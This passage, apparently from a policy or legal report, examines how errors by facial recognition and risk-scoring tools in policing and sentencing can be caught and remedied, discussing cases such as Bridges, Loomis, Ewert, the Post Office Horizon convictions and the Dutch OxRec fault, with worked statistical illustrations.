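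The 22 stops are more relevant to human review than the 81%, because officers had looked at each of these matches and believed it. They were wrong 64% of the time, though the sample is small and they had only moments to decide before the person walked away. Fussey and Murray also observed a presumption in favour of intervening. This is close to automation bias and is the reverse of the rule for air passengers, which requires staff to drop a match they cannot support.

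The police could settle most of these cases within minutes by asking for identification. But they had to stop the person to ask, so they could correct a mistake only by putting an innocent man through the stop he would have complained about.

### The human failsafe in *Bridges*

South Wales Police used similar facial recognition technology and relied on human review to defend it in court. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned in Cardiff, challenged the force and won on appeal. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, calls this the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The judges held that the force's use of it was not "in accordance with law", as the right to private life requires, and that the force had not properly assessed the effect on data protection.

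The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which obliges British public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes. It had never investigated whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. The force responded that officers did not act on a match unless two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to.

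In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal rejected this "human failsafe" for two reasons. The equality duty concerns the process a public body must follow, not whether its decisions are right. Humans also make mistakes, particularly about identity, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries that an honest witness may have identified the wrong person.

A simple calculation supports the judges' view. Suppose equal numbers of women and men walk past, the software wrongly flags 40 women and eight men, and the officers spot three-quarters of the false matches in each group. They still stop ten innocent women and two innocent men. The review has prevented 36 wrongful stops, but women are still five times as likely as men to be stopped by mistake.

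### How a match affects a witness

A wrong match can do more damage in an investigation than on the street, because detectives may use it to obtain evidence that looks independent. It typically happens like this:

1. The software returns the faces most like the one in a still from a shop camera. If the thief's photograph is not in the database, the list consists entirely of innocent people who look like him.

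2. A detective goes through the list and picks a man who looks right. He was always likely to find one, since resemblance is what put these people on the list.

3. The detective shows a witness six photographs, including this man's. The other five fit the thief's general description, say a heavily built man in his forties, while the suspect's face resembles the thief's own.

4. The witness compares the photographs with what she remembers and picks the closest. If the thief is not among them, that will probably be the lookalike.

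5. The detective now has a software match and an eyewitness, and treats them as two pieces of evidence. Both may rest on the same resemblance.

6. The witness has studied the suspect's photograph, and her memory of it may blend with her memory of the thief. By the time of a trial, she may be more certain than she was at first.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much weaker the identification becomes. Suppose the detective thinks there is a 50% chance that his suspect is the thief. Suppose also that the witness would pick the real thief 70% of the time. If an innocent suspect looked no more like the thief than the other five men, a witness who guessed would pick him one time in six. Her choice should then raise the detective's estimate to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.167), or 81%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom she would pick half the time, the estimate should rise only to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5),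 or 58%, even though she has done nothing differently and the form in the file looks the same.

Robert Williams went through most of these steps in Detroit. A man stole watches from a shop in 2018, and a facial recognition search returned Williams's driving licence photograph. Detectives then put him in a photo lineup. The witness was a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, so she was in effect repeating the software's comparison. Police arrested Williams at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During the interview he held a still from the video next to his face to show that the man in it was someone else. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based only on a facial recognition result, or on a lineup that follows directly from one.

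Other police forces have since made similar mistakes. New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure in April 2025, The New York Times reported that August. The software had suggested him, and the victim then picked out his photograph, although she had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter. He spent more than two days in custody. His phone's location data put him miles away at the time of the offence, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

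According to local news reports from March 2026, a facial recognition search led police in Fargo, North Dakota, to suspect Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, of a series of bank frauds. A detective looked at her driving licence and social media photographs and decided that her features, build and hair matched the fraudster's. She spent more than five months in jail. Her lawyer then obtained bank records that showed she was in Tennessee when the frauds took place, and prosecutors dismissed the charges in December 2025.

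Three cases cannot show how often this happens, since people learn of a wrongful arrest only when someone discovers the mistake. But in each case, evidence that could have cleared the suspect existed before the arrest. The output could be checked, and people had checked it, with an eyewitness's help in New York.

Most of the checks that worked better used a fact that had played no part in the match. The software flagged Maria Silva because of her name, and the reviewer looked at her date of birth. The painted lines on the road provide a check that does not depend on the radar. The Fargo detective, by contrast, repeated the software's comparison of two faces, and a similar face was the one thing Lipps was certain to share with the suspect. Queensland's reviewers also look at the image that the software used, but it is probably easier to see whether a driver is wearing a seat belt than whether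 two photographs show the same stranger.

Reliable correction seems to require a checkable output, because without one a reviewer cannot know whether an override has removed an error or added one. The reviewer also needs an independent fact to check the output against, time to look for that fact, and an instruction to let the person go if they cannot find it.

### Two reviewers

To guard against false matches, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act bars anyone from acting on a match from remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. A search with a still from a shop camera would normally count, but a passport gate that compares a traveller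 with her own passport would not.

A second officer catches more errors when the two review the match separately. Suppose each officer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% would get past both. If the second officer sees the first one's signature and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%. The true figure will usually lie somewhere between, even when the officers never speak to each other, because a face that closely resembles the thief's is likely to fool both of them.

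EU or national law can waive the separate verification in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to someone's detention in these areas. The Digital Omnibus has also postponed the duty for these systems until December 2027.

The Act does not say what the two people should look at. Two New York detectives could have complied with the rule by separately comparing the photographs in the Trevis Williams case and confirming the match. Checking his height against the victim's description would have been a better test, even if only one detective had done it.

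## Can a court correct the decision, and in time?

If every earlier check misses an error, the defendant can still ask a court to correct the decision. The best-known ruling on such a request is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Loomis lost, although the judges shared several of his doubts about COMPAS.

### How Loomis challenged his score

Prosecutors charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting. They believed he had driven the car during the shooting, but he said he had only driven it afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

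The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. It also included a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

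Loomis asked the judge who had sentenced him to hold a new sentencing hearing. His expert testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge could not know whether it had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that he had used the scores only to support his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

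On appeal, Loomis argued that using COMPAS at sentencing violated due process for three reasons:

1. He could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, including an entry of 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong.

2. A sentence should depend on the individual, while COMPAS describes groups. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but thought that a judge who also weighed other factors would simply have fuller information.

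3. COMPAS took his sex into account. The two sides could not even agree on how. The state said that the tool compared men with men and women with women, and Loomis said that nobody outside the company knew. The court held that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on it.

The first reply covers only errors in the inputs. A Dutch probation client could have checked every answer in his OxRec file without discovering that the software had the wrong formulas.

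The court also lacked information. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, recalled that the judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief, though Abrahamson wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

### A score that may count but not decide

The court allowed judges to use COMPAS within limits. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score has to list these limits and warn the judge that:

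- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
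- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but not how to adjust the score. If she reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants, she cannot tell whether a score of 8 should be a 7 or a 5. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would at least have given a higher court something to review.

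The limits are also hard to reconcile with one use the court approved, diverting low-risk offenders who would otherwise go to prison. Suppose two burglars with similar records are both heading for prison, and the judge diverts the one with the lower score. The other goes to prison because his score was higher, although the judge was not supposed to use scores to decide whether anyone went to prison.

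Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" a COMPAS score but may not "rely" on it. An appeals court would struggle to tell from a transcript which a judge had done.

In Loomis's case, the court concluded that the judge had given the COMPAS score little or no weight. The judge had known the score's main limits from the presentence report and had given other reasons for the sentence. Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

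### If the score made no difference

This reasoning puts a defendant in a difficult position, because a court has something to correct only if the score affected his sentence, and in that case he should have been able to test the score.

But a factor can matter without being decisive in every case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a judge gives points to the reasons against probation and refuses it when the total is above 10:

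| | Crime | Record | Risk score | Total with score | Total without score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant A | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 13 |
| Defendant B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Defendant C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The score makes no difference to A or C, but B goes to prison because of it, even though it is the least important of the judge's three reasons. She could truthfully tell all three defendants that the score was only one factor among several.

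Sentence length is even more sensitive to a score than a yes-or-no decision is, because a score can change it by a small amount. Nobody would call a score decisive if it added two months to a six-year term, but the defendant would still spend two more months in prison because of it.

Earlier American law did not require the disputed information to be decisive either. In *Gardner*, the case about the confidential presentence report, it was enough that the death sentence rested "at least in part" on information that Gardner could not contest. The Wisconsin Supreme Court distinguished that case because Loomis had seen his scores and could dispute them.

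The main difficulty is showing whether a particular defendant is in A's position or B's. The main evidence in *Loomis* was the judge's statement, which may well have been true. According to the COMPAS report, Loomis had been returned to custody at least five times while on parole, and many judges would have refused him probation for that alone. But people do not always know what influenced them, and this judge had never considered the case without the score. A randomised trial could show that scores lead judges to imprison some additional people, but it could not identify those people.

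Neither the Wisconsin court's approach nor the Dutch justice ministry's gives the person a remedy. The court believed a judge who said the score had made no difference, and the ministry, in defending OxRec, treated questions about a score's effect as unanswerable.

Appeal courts routinely disregard harmless errors, since otherwise one careless remark could undo a sound sentence. This is a good reason not to set aside every sentence in which the judge mentioned a score, but it makes the burden of proof very important. In Wisconsin, a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, and few defendants could do so against a judge who denies it.

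### Malenchik and the missing punctuation

The Indiana Supreme Court had reached a similar compromise six years earlier in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik, aged 20, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had assessed him with the LSI-R, which covers risk and needs such as work, family and companions, and the SASSI, which screens for drug and alcohol problems. Both scores were high. The judge sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

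Malenchik claimed that the judge had treated the scores as an aggravating circumstance, a fact that justifies a heavier sentence. The transcript did not settle the question because the court reporter had left out the punctuation. The judge had called the risk of reoffending "quite high" and then said "according to the LSIR and the SASSI". He could have been giving the scores as his reason for calling the risk high, or starting a new sentence about the treatment that Malenchik needed.

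The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had given enough other reasons, including Malenchik's record and the fact that he committed the offence while on probation. It held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and must not determine the total length of a sentence. But the court encouraged judges to use scores when deciding how someone serves the sentence.

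This role is bigger than it sounds because it includes deciding how much of a sentence to suspend. Malenchik's six-year sentence with two years suspended meant four years in prison, before any reduction for good behaviour. With four years suspended, it would have meant two. A score could therefore double someone's time in prison without changing the official length of the sentence.

The rule can also hurt people with low scores. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a companion case, decided the same day, in which a defendant complained that the trial judge had not counted his fairly low LSI-R score in his favour. Under *Malenchik*, the score could not be a mitigating circumstance. The rulings have lasted, and the list of later cases on vLex's *J.S. v. State* includes an Indiana appeal from April 2023.

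### When the authority has to prove that the tool works

Neither Loomis nor Malenchik could use the rules of evidence to demand proof that the tool was scientifically reliable, because those rules largely do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin or Indiana. The Indiana Supreme Court looked at the published research and was satisfied, while the Wisconsin court said it could not judge the research.

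The defence had more success in the SAVRY case, which a judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia decided in 2018. The young defendant, known as T.K., had pleaded guilty to a felony. He was about to finish high school, and the prosecutor and the probation agency agreed that he did not need to be locked up. The day before sentencing, the SAVRY results arrived and put this agreement in doubt.

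T.K.'s challenge succeeded because nobody had shown this use of SAVRY to be scientifically sound. His lawyers did not have to show that the tool was wrong about him, or how much it would influence the judge. The judge ruled before sentencing, so the ruling could prevent harm instead of repairing it. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, so the next young defendant in the same courthouse might have had to argue the same point again.

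The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) had wider consequences for the prison service. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The service used five tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Results from some of the tools influenced his security classification, whether he could leave prison under escort, and whether the service would recommend parole. The developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people.

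Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. A lower appeal court had held that Ewert had to prove that the tools gave false results for Indigenous prisoners, or were likely to. He could not prove this. His own expert thought the tools were probably affected by cultural bias but could not say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate.

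The Supreme Court of Canada required less of Ewert. He had to show only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, which in practice might mean showing that it had some reason to doubt the tools. The service had known about the doubts since 2000. It had studied some other tools for the same problem and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, but had never checked these five.

The government argued that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, because it only predicts more or less strongly. The court accepted this distinction for the sake of argument and replied that the service should then take steps to use scores that predict strongly. Two of the nine judges rejected the whole approach because they thought the law only required accurate records, such as the correct test results in a prisoner's file.

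Under the majority's approach, Ewert did not need outcome data on 150 comparable prisoners to make his case. The service had the records and was responsible for the research. If it wanted to keep using the tools, it had to find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and by how much.

He still lost his constitutional claims. To win them, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the service's aims, or that the tools actually overestimated their risk. The service's failure to do the research it should have done supported his claim under the accuracy law, but he needed the results of that research for his constitutional claims.

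Even on the claim he won, the court only declared that the service had broken the law, and did not change any decision about him. If he wanted to overturn his security classification or a refusal of leave, he had to challenge that decision in a separate case.

### Raw data from a speed camera

A German motorist challenged a fine and a one-month driving ban. He suspected that the speed camera had made a mistake, so he asked for information that was not in his case file, including the camera's raw measurement data.

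German courts treat readings from approved speed cameras as reliable if trained staff have used the device correctly. A court normally looks further only if the motorist can point to a specific sign of error. This saves a great deal of work in ordinary cases, but a motorist may need the raw data to find such a sign. In one case, the authority refused to provide the data, and the lower courts upheld the motorist's punishment.

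In November 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the lower courts had violated a motorist's right to a fair trial. Courts may still presume that approved cameras are accurate, but motorists must in principle be able to look for errors themselves, even in data outside the case file. They must ask in time, and the data must be connected to the accusation and potentially useful to their defence. The court did not find that the camera was wrong, but its ruling gave the motorist a way to check.

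This is more than Loomis received, although he faced years in prison. Part of the reason is that an expert with the raw data may be able to check a speed reading by recalculating it. An expert given the COMPAS formula could check the calculation of Loomis's score, but not whether he would reoffend.

The German right also covers only data that exist. In 2023, the Constitutional Court declined to take up a motorist's complaint in a case where the camera had not stored its raw data.

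### The Post Office convictions

The British Post Office scandal illustrates what can happen when courts trust software that defendants cannot examine. The case concerned computer evidence rather than risk scores or automated decisions. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing from local post offices, and people then decided to prosecute those who ran them.

Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence about Horizon's faults. In 2010, Seema Misra went to prison while pregnant, although her lawyers had argued that the software might be to blame and had asked for more of its data.

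The shortfalls that Horizon reported could in principle be checked, because the money was either missing or it wasn't. But a postmaster who wanted to prove that no money was missing usually had to rely on Horizon's own accounts. Each court also saw only one branch with a shortfall, much as each Dutch probation officer saw only one plausible percentage.

The High Court found in December 2019 that faults in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. Individual appeals were so slow that Parliament passed a law in May 2024 to quash most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, by which time some of the people convicted had died.

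### What happens while the person waits

Ewert complained to the prison service about the tools in April 2000. The service promised to get an independent opinion but never did. In June 2005 it closed his complaint, saying it was reviewing its assessment tools. The Federal Court dismissed his case in 2007, largely because this review was under way, and an appeal court agreed in 2008 that he had gone to court too early. There was no evidence that the service ever finished the review. His claim came to trial in 2015, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2018. Matychuk, in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, describes the dispute as eighteen years of litigation.

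The promise of an internal review therefore left him worse off, because it delayed the judicial review. A court that waits for an authority to correct itself should probably give that authority a deadline.

American appeals are faster, but still too slow for short sentences. Malenchik's appeal began in February 2009, according to the case numbers, and the final ruling came 16 months later. In *Loomis*, the last stage alone took ten months, from September 2015 to July 2016. A ruling after that long could still help someone serving a six-year prison term, but it would come too late for someone serving six months.

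Detention before trial is even harder to correct in time. Angela Lipps, who was wrongly suspected of the Fargo bank frauds, spent months in jail even though her bank records could clear her. A person detained because of a risk score has no such records to look for, and the case may end before a higher court can consider the score.

Suppose the shoplifter's judge refuses to release him because of his scores. An appeal would take six weeks. After ten days, the prosecutor offers to let him go home that afternoon if he pleads guilty, with the days he has already spent in jail as his whole sentence. Even if he has a good defence, he may accept in order to keep his new job. If he does, no court will rule on his scores, and the conviction will count against him the next time someone calculates them.

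There is good evidence that pretrial detention affects convictions and later employment. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who were randomly assigned to stricter or more lenient bail judges. Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more people pleaded guilty, and it made people less likely to have a formal job later. A ruling that the detention was unjustified would not undo the plea or bring back the job.

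Courts can sometimes decide a question after the defendant's own case has ended. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the US Supreme Court recognised that pretrial detention is often too short for anyone to complete a challenge to it, and let a group of detainees continue their case after their own detention had ended. Such a ruling can change the rules for later defendants, but it cannot undo the detention of those who brought the case.

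Police attention may never produce a decision that someone can appeal. Suppose software puts a man on a list of likely offenders, and patrols start to watch his street. Over the next year, officers stop his car 11 times for violations such as a broken light or a late signal. He can contest each stop, but he has received no order telling him he is on the list. If he finds out and goes to court, the officers can cite the violations and say they would have stopped him anyway.

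## What would make the remedy effective?

The man whose car the police keep stopping cannot challenge a list he does not know about. Someone else has to check the software for him, preferably before the police start using it. Other proposals apply after a decision, such as a second tool on appeal, better human review, or a search for everyone a faulty tool has affected. Some campaigners want to end the use of risk scores altogether. There seem to be no field trials of these proposals in criminal justice, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and on experience in other areas.

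### Certification before use

Lasagni and Contissa would rather have experts certify a tool before anyone uses it than leave a judge without technical training to assess it. A public authority would take part in the certification or oversee it. The developer would have to document the tool's design, its data and the skills its users need, and produce solid evidence that the tool suits its purpose. Auditors would recheck the tool periodically, and more often for riskier uses.

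Lasagni and Contissa's model is the EU's regulation of medical devices, which sorts devices into four classes by purpose and risk. The manufacturer of a class I device can assess it alone, while a class III device must be assessed by an outside body and a group of experts. In criminal justice, the class would depend on what the tool is for and at which stage of the proceedings officials use it. An independent auditor would inspect the source code, so the developer could still keep it secret from competitors. Lasagni and Contissa suggest that a public body, perhaps a special parliamentary committee, carry out the audit.

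They think certification could be enough when little is at stake, for example when the only penalty is a fine. This seems too generous, because a certified camera can still misread a muddy number plate, and they themselves say that European law requires full judicial review of punishments.

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require a "conformity assessment" of high-risk law enforcement tools, which is a check that a tool meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider will do this assessment alone for most law enforcement tools, including those that predict reoffending and so may help to keep people in jail. Manufacturers of class I medical devices also assess their own products.

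The rules are stricter for biometric systems such as facial recognition. The provider may choose to assess its own system only if it has followed official technical standards or specifications in full. Otherwise an outside body has to do it, and if the system is for the police, that body is the public authority that enforces the Act. (The Digital Omnibus amended Article 43 in 2026, so some of these details may have changed.)

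This division is hard to justify if later review is supposed to catch what the assessment misses. A reviewer can compare a facial recognition match with an alibi but has nothing similar to check a risk score against, so risk tools need an outside check in advance more than facial recognition does. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to risk tools, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

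Existing tools also have a long time to comply. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the international law firm Orrick, systems on the market before 2 December 2027 generally have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security reported that the justice inspectorate therefore expects the Act to apply to OxRec from 2030, twelve years after probation officers began using it.

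Certification would have caught OxRec's swapped formulas only if the assessor had tested the Dutch software, because the formulas the developers published were correct. Lasagni and Contissa want a certificate to cover the users and the rules they follow as well as the technology. That should include how an agency installs a tool and trains its staff. But if the Dutch probation service counts as the provider of its own version, under self-assessment the service would check its own software, and it missed this fault for seven years.

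A certificate can also make a defendant's position worse. German courts presume that approved speed cameras are accurate, and a judge might treat a certified risk score the same way, even though the certificate would show at most that the tool works well enough in general. Certification would help the defendant only if the rules gave him the test results, so that he could check, for example, whether anyone had tested the tool on people like him.

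Ben Green proposes a tougher check in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in this kind of decision. It would need evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm and that they decide better with it than without it. The agency would have to publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

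Green does not want to ban government algorithms, but few risk tools seem likely to pass his test currently. In the Dane County trial, the PSA made no statistically significant difference to the judge's errors, so a county with only that result could not adopt it. Better evidence takes years to gather because researchers have to wait to see who is arrested.

### A second system on appeal

Lasagni and Contissa also want people whose liberty is at stake to have a right to a second automated assessment. If a trial court relied on system X, the defendant could ask the appeal court for a new assessment by system Z. Each judicial district would keep a register of certified systems from different manufacturers, so the appeal court could choose one the trial court had not used. This would give defendants who cannot afford an expert something like an expert's second opinion.

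The idea comes from aviation. Engineers give the same information to several systems that do the same job but come from different teams and have different designs and components. A fault in one system is then less likely to affect the others.

How much this would help a defendant depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly flags 20% of the people who would not reoffend. The share whom both wrongly flag is

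p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is 0.2 and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Out of 1,000 people who would not reoffend, the first system flags 200. The second then gives these results:

| Relation between the errors | Second system also flags | Second system clears |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 (4% of the 1,000) | 160 |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 152 (15%) | 48 |
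| Identical | 200 (20%) | 0 |

If the two systems' errors are independent, the second system has an 80% chance of clearing someone the first wrongly flagged. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, that chance falls to 24%.

Different risk tools are quite likely to make strongly correlated errors, because they use much the same facts, above all age and criminal record, and developers usually test them against arrests or convictions. If the police arrest young men in one neighbourhood more often than equally law-abiding men elsewhere, two tools from rival companies could both overestimate the risk those young men pose. Aircraft engineers face the same problem but can choose components that fail for different reasons, whereas developers of risk tools have to rely on data from the same criminal justice system.

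The second tool will also clear some people who would reoffend. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 defendants would reoffend, and that each tool flags 60% of them and 20% of the other 700. The first tool flags 320 people, 180 of whom would reoffend (56%). If the correlation between the two tools' flags is 0.7 in both groups, the second tool flags 265 of these 320 people and clears 55. About 60% of the 265 would reoffend, so the second flag adds very little to the first. About 39% of the 55 people cleared would also reoffend.

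The disagreement is therefore informative, since it moves the estimate from 56% to 39%. But a court can only know this if someone has run both tools on thousands of past cases and recorded the outcomes. Otherwise the judge has two scores and no way to tell which is right. Lasagni and Contissa hope that she could compare the two assessments using ordinary human logic. Yet they also argue that judges lack the skills to review one such assessment, and they do not explain how a second would supply them. If she simply prefers the score that fits her impression of the defendant, the second system will only reinforce that impression.

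If one tool gives a man a 20% risk and another gives him 40%, both may be well calibrated, because each compares him with a different group of people. This makes aviation a poor guide for reviewing such scores. A plane has only one altitude, so when two altimeters disagree, the pilot knows that at least one is wrong.

A legislature should settle in advance what the judge should do, since this is a question of policy. It could tell her to use the lower score, as Singh and Castillo suggest for equally good models, to average the two, or to disregard both and decide on the other evidence. If the state has to justify a detention, disregarding both scores seems the best rule, because the judge no longer has to pretend that she can tell which is right. The drawback is that if she released all 55 people in the example, about 22 would reoffend.

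Getting a second opinion from another tool would also be difficult in practice. The PSA uses nine facts, mostly from court records, while Lasagni and Contissa report that the COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions. A defendant assessed with the PSA might have to answer all 137 to get a second opinion from COMPAS. Lasagni and Contissa also point out that it is uncertain whether people have a right to refuse such a questionnaire when their answers may lead to a harsher sentence.

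A second program that uses the *same* formula would be much more useful for finding faults. If two teams separately program a published formula, their results should be identical, so any difference proves that at least one program is wrong. The Dutch probation service could have discovered its swapped formulas this way within days of introducing OxRec. A second program would cost little for a tool with 13 questions, and the service could run it without waiting for an appeal.

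### Changing the human review

Officials could record their own judgement before they see the score. In the two experiments on legal judgements, people who did so were less affected by a wrong AI assessment, although they may also have gained less from a right one. This step would add little work for a Dutch probation officer, who already finishes her research before she opens OxRec.

The record of the first answer might be more useful than the improvement in judgement. If an officer or judge writes "medium", then sees a score of "high" and changes the answer to "high", the file shows that the score probably changed their mind. The Dutch ministry could then no longer say that nobody can reconstruct what officers would have written without OxRec, and an appeal court in a case like Loomis's would have evidence besides the judge's word. However, an officer who knows that a percentage is about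 to appear may not think hard about the first answer, and a judge who has committed herself to "medium" may be reluctant to change it even when the score is right.

Officials could also be required to explain why they follow a score. Dutch officers had to give reasons only when they departed from OxRec, so agreeing with it was less work. The campaign group Fair Trials, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence for Use in Criminal Justice Systems in the EU*, calls for full, individual reasons for every decision that an AI system influences. If officers spent ten extra minutes on each of the roughly 34,000 assessments a year in which they agree with OxRec, this would take about 5,700 hours, or the working time of three or four people. That is manageable, but officers could easily end up copying the same paragraph from one file to the next.

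Fair Trials also wants it to be easy for officials to overrule an assessment that is unfavourable to the defendant. Both demands make sense if judges have to give fuller reasons the more they restrict someone's liberty, whatever the software recommends. In the Utah trial, judges often set cash bail when the PSA recommended release. Under such a rule, they would have had to give reasons in those cases. The rule reflects a view that wrongly restricting someone's liberty is worse than wrongly releasing them. It would not in itself make review more accurate, because it would also make it easier to release someone whom the tool had rightly rated as dangerous.

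The same proposals would give the defence more information. The authorities would have to tell defendants whenever a system may have influenced a decision, from the first investigation to the sentence. They would also have to disclose everything a defendant needs to contest the output, in terms he can understand without an expert, and could not withhold any of it on grounds of commercial secrecy. He would have access to an expert for the parts that no layperson could follow. These measures would largely meet the first condition for an effective remedy, that the person can get the relevant information.

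All defendants in a county are assessed with the same tool, so a public defender's office could commission one thorough analysis of it and use that in hundreds of cases. The office should then not need to pay an expert in every bail case, which would be very expensive. Only each defendant's data would need a separate check.

The third condition is a competent and independent reviewer, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive lets a police force appoint its own employee. A reviewer from outside the force, with the power to reverse the decision and a statistician to consult, could better judge a complaint about the tool itself. However, she would know less about the force's practice and need more time to read the file. She would also be no better than an insider at telling whether a correctly calculated score is wrong about a particular person.

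The last change would be to suspend the measure until the review is over. This is simple for a speeding fine, because the authority can wait for its money. For someone in jail, suspension means release before anyone has looked at his complaint, so every detained person would ask for a review. A compromise is to suspend the score instead. If nobody has reviewed the score within, say, two days, a judge would have to decide again without it. The shoplifter, whose appeal would take six weeks, would at least have a new hearing before the prosecutor offered to release him in return for a guilty plea.

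### Errors that affect everyone

All these reviews start with one person's case. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, explain why that is not enough for some errors. They call the bias of an individual official "retail bias" and that of an automated system "wholesale bias". Their example is a caseworker who unconsciously favours people with asymmetrical eyebrows. She handles 12 cases a day on 250 days a year, so her bias affects about 3,000 people. If an organisation with 30 offices of ten caseworkers each has to use software with the same bias, the software's bias affects up to 900,000 people a year.

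Suppose the software's bias changes the outcome for 2% of these people, or 18,000. If one in 50 of them complains and reviewers correct every case they receive, they will help 360 people and leave the other 17,640 with the wrong decision.

Someone has to examine many cases together to find a wholesale error. The most direct way is a regular calibration check. By the formula used earlier for the analyst's sample, about 3,200 cases with a score of 20% are enough to detect that these people reoffend at a rate of 22%. The Dutch probation service uses OxRec about 43,500 times a year, so it would have enough cases within a year even if only one score in ten was close to 20%. But OxRec's estimates cover the following two years, so the first full results would arrive in the third year. The software therefore still needs a quick test before use.

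The analyst would also have to check each group separately. OxRec's swapped formulas pushed the scores of detained people and other people in opposite directions, so the two errors could have partly cancelled out in an overall average.

After its investigation, the inspectorate recommended both kinds of check, along with retraining OxRec periodically and retesting the software after every change. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the probation service accepted all the recommendations and is drawing up an evaluation protocol and a document accounting for the use of each tool. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reported that the inspectorate will check progress every six months.

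Someone also needs the power to stop a faulty tool. Struijs and Van Bruggen record that the Dutch ministry had known about the inspectorate's provisional findings since mid-2025, but that OxRec stayed in use for months while the probation service prepared to work without it. To prevent such a delay, agencies could be required to write down how their staff would work without a tool before they may use it, and to practise this for a few days a year. A regulator could then order an agency to stop using the tool at once without worrying that the courts would get no advice.

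### Telling people and reopening their cases

Stopping the tool does not help the people it has already affected. The authority has to find them and tell them about the error, since they have no reason to suspect one. The Dutch government's answers to parliament mention neither step. In a second set of answers, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government says that the probation service will keep its partner organisations informed about the improvements. These partners are bodies such as the courts and the prosecution service, not the people with the wrong scores.

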